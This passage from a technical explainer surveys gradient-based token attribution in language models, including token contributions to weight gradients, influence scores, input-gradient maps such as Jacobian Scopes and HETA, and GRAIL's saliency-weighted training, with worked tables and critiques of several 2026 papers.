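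Katz and colleagues measured the rank for 100 prompts on GPT-2 and Llama 2. It equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time in every layer except the last, where it was 1. Their loss depended only on the prediction after the final token, and no attention follows the last MLP, so that MLP's outputs at other positions could not affect the loss.

### The output layer

At the output matrix, both vectors have a simple meaning. The activation is the hidden state h_u. The gradient is the prediction error r_u, as in the last layer of an image classifier, with one entry per token in the vocabulary. The contribution of position u is r_u h_uᵀ, and its norm is

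‖r_u‖ × ‖h_u‖

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Paris", "Lyon" and "London", the correct next token is "Paris", and the hidden state has a norm of 10.

| Probabilities of Paris, Lyon and London | Prediction error | Norm of the error | Norm of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| 1%, 98%, 1% | (−0.99, 0.98, 0.01) | 1.39 | 13.9 |

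If the hidden states have similar lengths, a map of these norms mostly shows where the model failed to predict the next token. Computing the map requires only a forward pass, as with GradNorm.

*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut to search for influential training texts. It also reports that the output matrix has an unusually large gradient. In the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo, the squared norm of this gradient was 27.8 times the average for a transformer layer. A token map that adds up squared norms over the whole network could therefore depend heavily on the output matrix.

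The dot product of two positions' contributions is (r_u · r_v)(h_u · h_v). The first factor is large only if the model made errors on the same tokens at both positions, so it reflects shared words more than shared meaning. Ran and colleagues illustrate this with the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket." Among seven candidate texts, the dot product ranked "Feline dozing on coverlet" sixth, behind advertisements for cat food and blankets.

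They then multiplied the error by the transposed output matrix, which maps errors on related words to similar vectors. The paraphrase rose to fourth place, ahead of the advertisements, though this is only one hand-picked query. The new vector is also the gradient that the output matrix passes back to the rest of the network.

### Reading gradients as words

Write e_k for the row of the output matrix that belongs to token k, and p_k for that token's predicted probability. If we ignore normalisation, the gradient that enters the last transformer layer is

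Σ_k p_k e_k − e_target

A training step subtracts the gradient, so it moves the hidden state towards the vector of the correct token and away from the vectors of the tokens that the model predicted. Each layer adds its output to its input, and this direct path carries the gradient back to earlier layers without much change.

Katz and colleagues tried to read gradients with the logit lens, which earlier work had applied to activations and weights. The technique multiplies a vector inside the network by the output matrix and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Katz and colleagues used a single training step to teach a model a new answer, such as "Paris" after "Lionel Messi plays for", and read the vectors that made up the gradient.

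In most layers, the new answer was among the lowest-ranked tokens for the vector at the last token of the prompt. This is expected because the gradient descent step subtracts the vector. In an edit that changed the answer to "Pikachu is a type of" from "Pokémon" to "music", the two words appeared at opposite ends of the ranking, so the step removes "Pokémon" and adds "music".

They describe the update of an MLP as "imprint and shift":

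- **Imprint:** the step adds copies of the inputs x_u to the neurons of the first matrix, or subtracts them. Each neuron then responds more or less strongly to similar inputs.
- **Shift:** the step subtracts copies of the gradients g_u from the second matrix, which moves its output towards the new answer.

Token u's term in the weight gradient is the outer product g_u x_uᵀ, so after a gradient descent step of size ε, that term changes the matrix's output for the same input x_u by −ε‖x_u‖² g_u.

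Katz and colleagues found that most tokens contributed little to the weight gradients. In GPT-2 XL, the largest gradients were at the subject of the sentence in the early layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers. Their plots show only the norm of g_u, which is one of the two factors that NormGrad multiplies.

Large vectors can also be hard to read. In one layer of GPT-2 medium, the gradients at "Messi" and "for" both had a norm of 0.165, while those at the other four tokens had norms between 0.026 and 0.067. The vector at "for" gave "Paris" and "Copenhagen" at the bottom of the ranking, but the vector at "Messi" gave fragments such as "igmat" and "tain".

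The new answer appears in the gradient partly because the formula above contains that answer's vector. A stronger test is whether the vector is enough to change the model's answer. Katz and colleagues skipped the backward pass and added the outer product of the last token's input and the new answer's vector to one MLP matrix. In 1,000 edits of GPT-2 XL, this changed the answer to the original prompt about as reliably as leading editing methods.

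Editing with one token's term did less well than the editing method ROME on paraphrases of the prompt and at leaving other facts unchanged. One token's term can still be enough to change an answer, but the experiment doesn't show what the other terms contribute. It also concerns single edits with plain gradient steps, unlike ordinary training.

### Splitting an influence score over tokens

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example affects a model's output on a query. The simplest score, GradDot, is the dot product of the example's weight gradient and the query's, which is positive if a small gradient step on the example lowers the loss on the query.

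Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for such scores, show that GradDot splits exactly over the tokens of the training text. Let R be the gradient of one matrix for the query. The score of position u is

g_uᵀ R x_u

and the scores of all positions add up to the score of the whole text. To cover several matrices, one adds up each position's scores.

Suppose the three-location example now describes three tokens of a training text, and the query's gradient is R = [1, 2; 0, 1].

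| Token | x_u | g_u | Norm of contribution | Influence on the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (3, −4) | 25 | 18 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | (−1, 0) | 5 | −5 |
| Total | | | | 18 |

Tokens 1 and 3 have the same norm but opposite influence. Unlike the norms, the influence scores have signs and add up correctly, but they describe the text's effect on only one query.

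The split works for any R that does not depend on the training text. This includes K-FAC and EK-FAC, which adjust the query's gradient for the curvature of the loss before taking the dot product. (K-FAC is the approximation that Grosse and Martens extended to convolutional layers.)

Token contributions do not add up to the total for scores based on Adam's update, because Adam divides each weight's step by a quantity that includes the square of the gradient. If one token contributes 3 to a weight's gradient and another contributes −2, the square of the total is 1, but the squares of the parts add up to 13. There is no unique way to assign shares of this difference of 12 to the two tokens.

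Absolute values cause a similar problem. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to raise its loss on the query and another to lower it, then compare the two copies' losses on each training text. They use the absolute value of the difference, which, unlike the signed difference, doesn't split into a sum over the predicted tokens.

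This matters because a score that splits may be less accurate. Liu and colleagues trained three models on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times with a different passage left out each time. They compared the resulting changes in loss on 64 other passages with the changes the scores predicted. The table gives the average rank correlations for EK-FAC and AdamW-influence, which follows the updates of a common version of Adam.

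| Model | EK-FAC (splits over tokens) | AdamW-influence (does not split) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.664 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.434 | 0.639 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.402 | 0.633 |

(For the two larger models, AdamW-influence used only a random sample of the weights, since the full version ran out of memory.)

The comparison tests whole passages. For single tokens, the library's authors give three examples as illustrations. In one, the query was a prompt for the language model Pythia-410M to complete a sentence about where Michael Jordan went to school, and the training text contained the answer, Wilmington. GradDot gave its highest score to the word "in" and its second highest to "Wil", the first part of the answer. It also highlighted much of the rest of the paragraph. K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked "Wil" first and highlighted almost nothing after the school's name.

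In another example, the answer was the band name "Slayer". All three methods ranked the first part of the name as the most important token, but their scores differed on whether the text as a whole helps. GradDot gave it −82, while K-FAC and EK-FAC gave it a positive score.

### A position is not a word

Each score in such a heat map belongs to a position in the network, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the word at that position was influential. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into x_u before the layer receives it, and the gradient g_u combines the errors of all the later predictions that the position affected. If a model gathers the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop can have a high score even though replacing it would change little.

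Scores can also be offset by one token, because the model predicts each token at the position before it. In "The capital of France is Paris", the model predicts "Paris" at "is", so learning to predict "Paris" can produce a high score at "is". This offset may also explain the high scores for "in" before "Wilmington" and for the first part of a name, where the model predicts the second part.

One can assign the influence to the predicted token instead. The loss is a sum over predictions, so each score has a part for every pair of a position where the weights act and a token the model has to predict. Suppose the scores for the end of the sentence are as follows.

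| Position | Predicting "is" | Predicting "Paris" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| "is" | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The entry for "is" predicting itself is zero because a position can't affect the prediction of its own token or of earlier ones. The most influential token is "France" if you add up the rows and "Paris" if you add up the columns. Both divisions are exact, so a heat map needs a label identifying which one it shows.

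Neither total measures the effect of removing the word from the training text. Dropping the word's term from the loss removes it as a prediction target. Removing it as an input is harder, because any replacement, including an embedding of zeros, is also an input. The same difficulty arises when filling in a masked patch of a picture.

### Do similar gradients mean similar content?

Influence scores are useful for finding training texts only if similar gradients reflect something that matters to the user. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested whether they reflect the task or the form of the answer. In most collections of questions the two go together, since tests of factual knowledge, for example, tend to be multiple-choice. Kim and colleagues separated them:

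1. They took questions from five benchmarks, which covered trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and computer code.
2. They rewrote each benchmark in seven answer formats. Two were binary (true/false and yes/no), four offered options with different labels (A–D, a–d, W–Z and 1–4), and one used JSON, a structured data format.
3. They computed the gradient of the loss on the answer for 64 questions from each of the 35 resulting datasets. They left out the embedding and output matrices, so that shared answer tokens could not create similarity there.
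4. They averaged the cosine similarity between the gradients of each pair of datasets and corrected it for how much the gradients varied within each dataset.

Datasets with the same kind of answer but different tasks had a similarity of about 0.4. Two versions of the same benchmark with different kinds of answer had a similarity of about zero, no higher than datasets that shared neither the task nor the kind of answer. The pattern held across eight models from four families, and from early pretraining to the finished chat model.

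Part of the reason may be the error term in the outer products. The backward pass starts from the prediction error, and two questions with the answers "A" and "C" produce errors on the same few tokens. The errors for "C" and for a JSON answer have much less in common, even if the question is the same. But shared tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because gradients also aligned between formats with different labels, such as A–D and 1–4.

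Kim and colleagues also examined the published selections from LESS, a method that uses gradient similarity to choose training data for a target benchmark. For MMLU, which is multiple-choice, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the available data. For BBH, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common, and for TydiQA, short answers were 1.9 times as common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these selections may still be useful, since training on the right format can raise benchmark scores. But the pattern weakens the claim that LESS finds examples that teach the required reasoning.

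The experiment averaged over all pairs of questions, which measures what the questions in a dataset have in common, and two trivia questions may share little except their format. It therefore doesn't rule out that gradients could be used to find the one text that states a particular fact. It also compared whole examples, so it doesn't show how form and content are divided among the tokens of a text.

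Berdoz and colleagues compared search methods for finding texts that affect a model's output. They trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and had it generate sentences. They then trained the model for one step on the texts that each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the generated sentence changed. With only the top text, the change was 159% for BM25, a search formula based on shared words, but only 3.9% for TrackStar, a gradient-based method. Random texts gave a change of 1.6%.

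BM25 outperformed TrackStar for every number of texts tested, and also on a collection of literary books. The test counts changes in either direction, and this version of TrackStar left out one of its usual corrections. Even so, anyone who uses gradients to search for training texts should check that the gradients do better than word matching.

### Which tokens of the prompt matter?

Input-gradient maps instead measure how sensitive the prediction is to the embedding of each token in the prompt. Gradient times input works as it does for pixels.

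Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, generalise the plain gradient. Let J_u be the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the embedding of token u. They choose a direction v in the space of hidden states and give the token the score

‖vᵀ J_u‖

which takes one backward pass for all the tokens together. They propose three directions:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the row of the output matrix for a chosen word. It is the norm of the gradient of that word's score, and so a close relative of the 2013 gradient map.
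- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change would alter the predicted probabilities most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of the hidden state itself. A longer hidden state makes all the differences between scores larger, so this measures each token's effect on the model's confidence.

The last two don't require the user to choose a word. This is useful in translation, for example, where several next words may be equally good. When a Llama model translated Dante, Fisher Scope linked the prediction "world" to the Italian "mondo", and it linked less certain predictions to whole phrases.

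The test zeroed the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. It used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a dataset for predicting the last word of a story passage, and 1,000 from a collection of German–English translations. A lower score is better. The table shows four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Llama-3.2 1B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
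|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.19 | −1.39 | −1.50 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.39 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 | −1.78 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.81 | −1.20 |

The best of the three Scope methods was significantly better than the better of the two older methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. Picking the best of three for each combination favours the Scope methods, but Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both older methods in 11 of the 12. Its lead was usually small, between 0.02 and 0.11, while every method did far better than random choice.

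The test measured the probability of one particular word, and in most cases two methods that ignored which word it was did at least as well as those designed to explain it. This result is fairly convincing even though setting embeddings to zero creates unfamiliar inputs, as grey patches do in pictures.

### Adding second derivatives

Saturation, the problem of vanishing gradients that led to Integrated Gradients, also affects token maps. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives, which can reveal curvature where the slope is flat. Their score for a token is

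M × (0.5 S + 0.5 I)

HETA combines a gradient method, an attention method and a removal test. S measures the second derivatives of the log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. I measures how much masking the token changes the predicted probabilities, and M estimates how much information attention carries from the token to the prediction.

Pramanik and colleagues evaluated HETA with Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which disturb the input in proportion to the attribution scores and measure how the predictions shift. On a dataset of long-range word associations, HETA had a Soft-NC score of 10.3 with the model GPT-J, compared with 1.87 for Integrated Gradients and 2.05 for the best of the other methods. The lead was similar on two larger models.

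HETA has an advantage on this test because its own calculation includes the effect of masking each token, which is similar to what the test measures. Pramanik and colleagues report that the scores fell when they removed any of the three parts, so the second derivatives seem to help, but the comparison with Integrated Gradients doesn't show by how much.

Their other main result is hard to interpret. They built texts from an irrelevant story followed by a passage with the answer to a question, and defined the score as the share of a map that fell on the passage minus the share that fell on the story. Since the shares add up to 1, the score cannot exceed 1, but the published scores for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10. They must therefore measure something else. The paper also calls the reference labels human-annotated in one place, although two AI models produced them.

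### Using a saliency map to steer training

Researchers usually use saliency maps to explain a trained model. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) uses them during training to decide how much the model should learn from each token.

They work with reinforcement learning for mathematics problems. The model writes several solutions, and the software checks the final answers and rewards the correct ones. In the standard method, GRPO, every token of a solution receives the same training signal, so filler words count as much as the decisive step. GRAIL changes this as follows:

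1. It computes the loss on the tokens of the final answer and the gradient of this loss with respect to each token's embedding.
2. It multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and takes the norm. In the terms used for images, this is a scaling layer with a norm as the aggregation rule.
3. It takes the logarithm of these scores, rescales them, and limits them to a fixed range.
4. It multiplies each token's training signal by the resulting weight.

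The input gradient thus controls how much each generated token adds to the weight gradient. Across five models and six mathematics benchmarks, GRAIL raised average accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over GRPO and did better in 28 of the 30 combinations. On the AIME 2024 competition, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.8%, or 10 more correct solutions out of 90.

This suggests that the scores contain useful information about what to learn, but Pala and colleagues also set some weights by hand. They always give the tokens of the final answer the maximum weight, since the saliency of these tokens is often low, and they give a neutral weight to the tokens that mark the answer's beginning and end. Part of the gain could come from the extra weight on the answer. Shuffling the other weights among the reasoning tokens would show how much of the gain depends on the saliency map.

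### What the two kinds of token map can tell a user

Suppose a language model outputs that Michael Jordan went to school in Wilmington. An input-gradient map scores the words of the prompt and might show that this answer depends more on the school's name than on Jordan's. A user can check this by changing either name and running the model again. But the map can't show where the model learned the school's location, because the calculation doesn't involve any training text.

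A token-level influence score starts from a training text and can identify the sentence that would push the model towards "Wilmington". However, the user needs access to the training data, and the software must compute a gradient for every text it considers. The score also describes how one more training step on the text would change the finished model. This may differ from the text's effect during the original training, when the weights were different.

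Someone about to fine-tune a model may have no particular query in mind. They can still use the norms of the token contributions to see which positions would change the weights most, and the logit lens can sometimes show in which direction. For the output matrix, this mostly amounts to finding the tokens the model predicts badly, which is simpler to do from the loss on each token.

Researchers have also tested input-gradient maps more thoroughly than influence scores, by removing tokens from thousands of passages. Liu and colleagues checked the influence scores of whole passages by retraining, but only gave examples of the scores for single tokens. One could test the single-token scores by leaving the highest-scoring positions out of the weight gradient over many training steps and measuring the loss on the query. A version of this experiment is also missing from the NormGrad papers.
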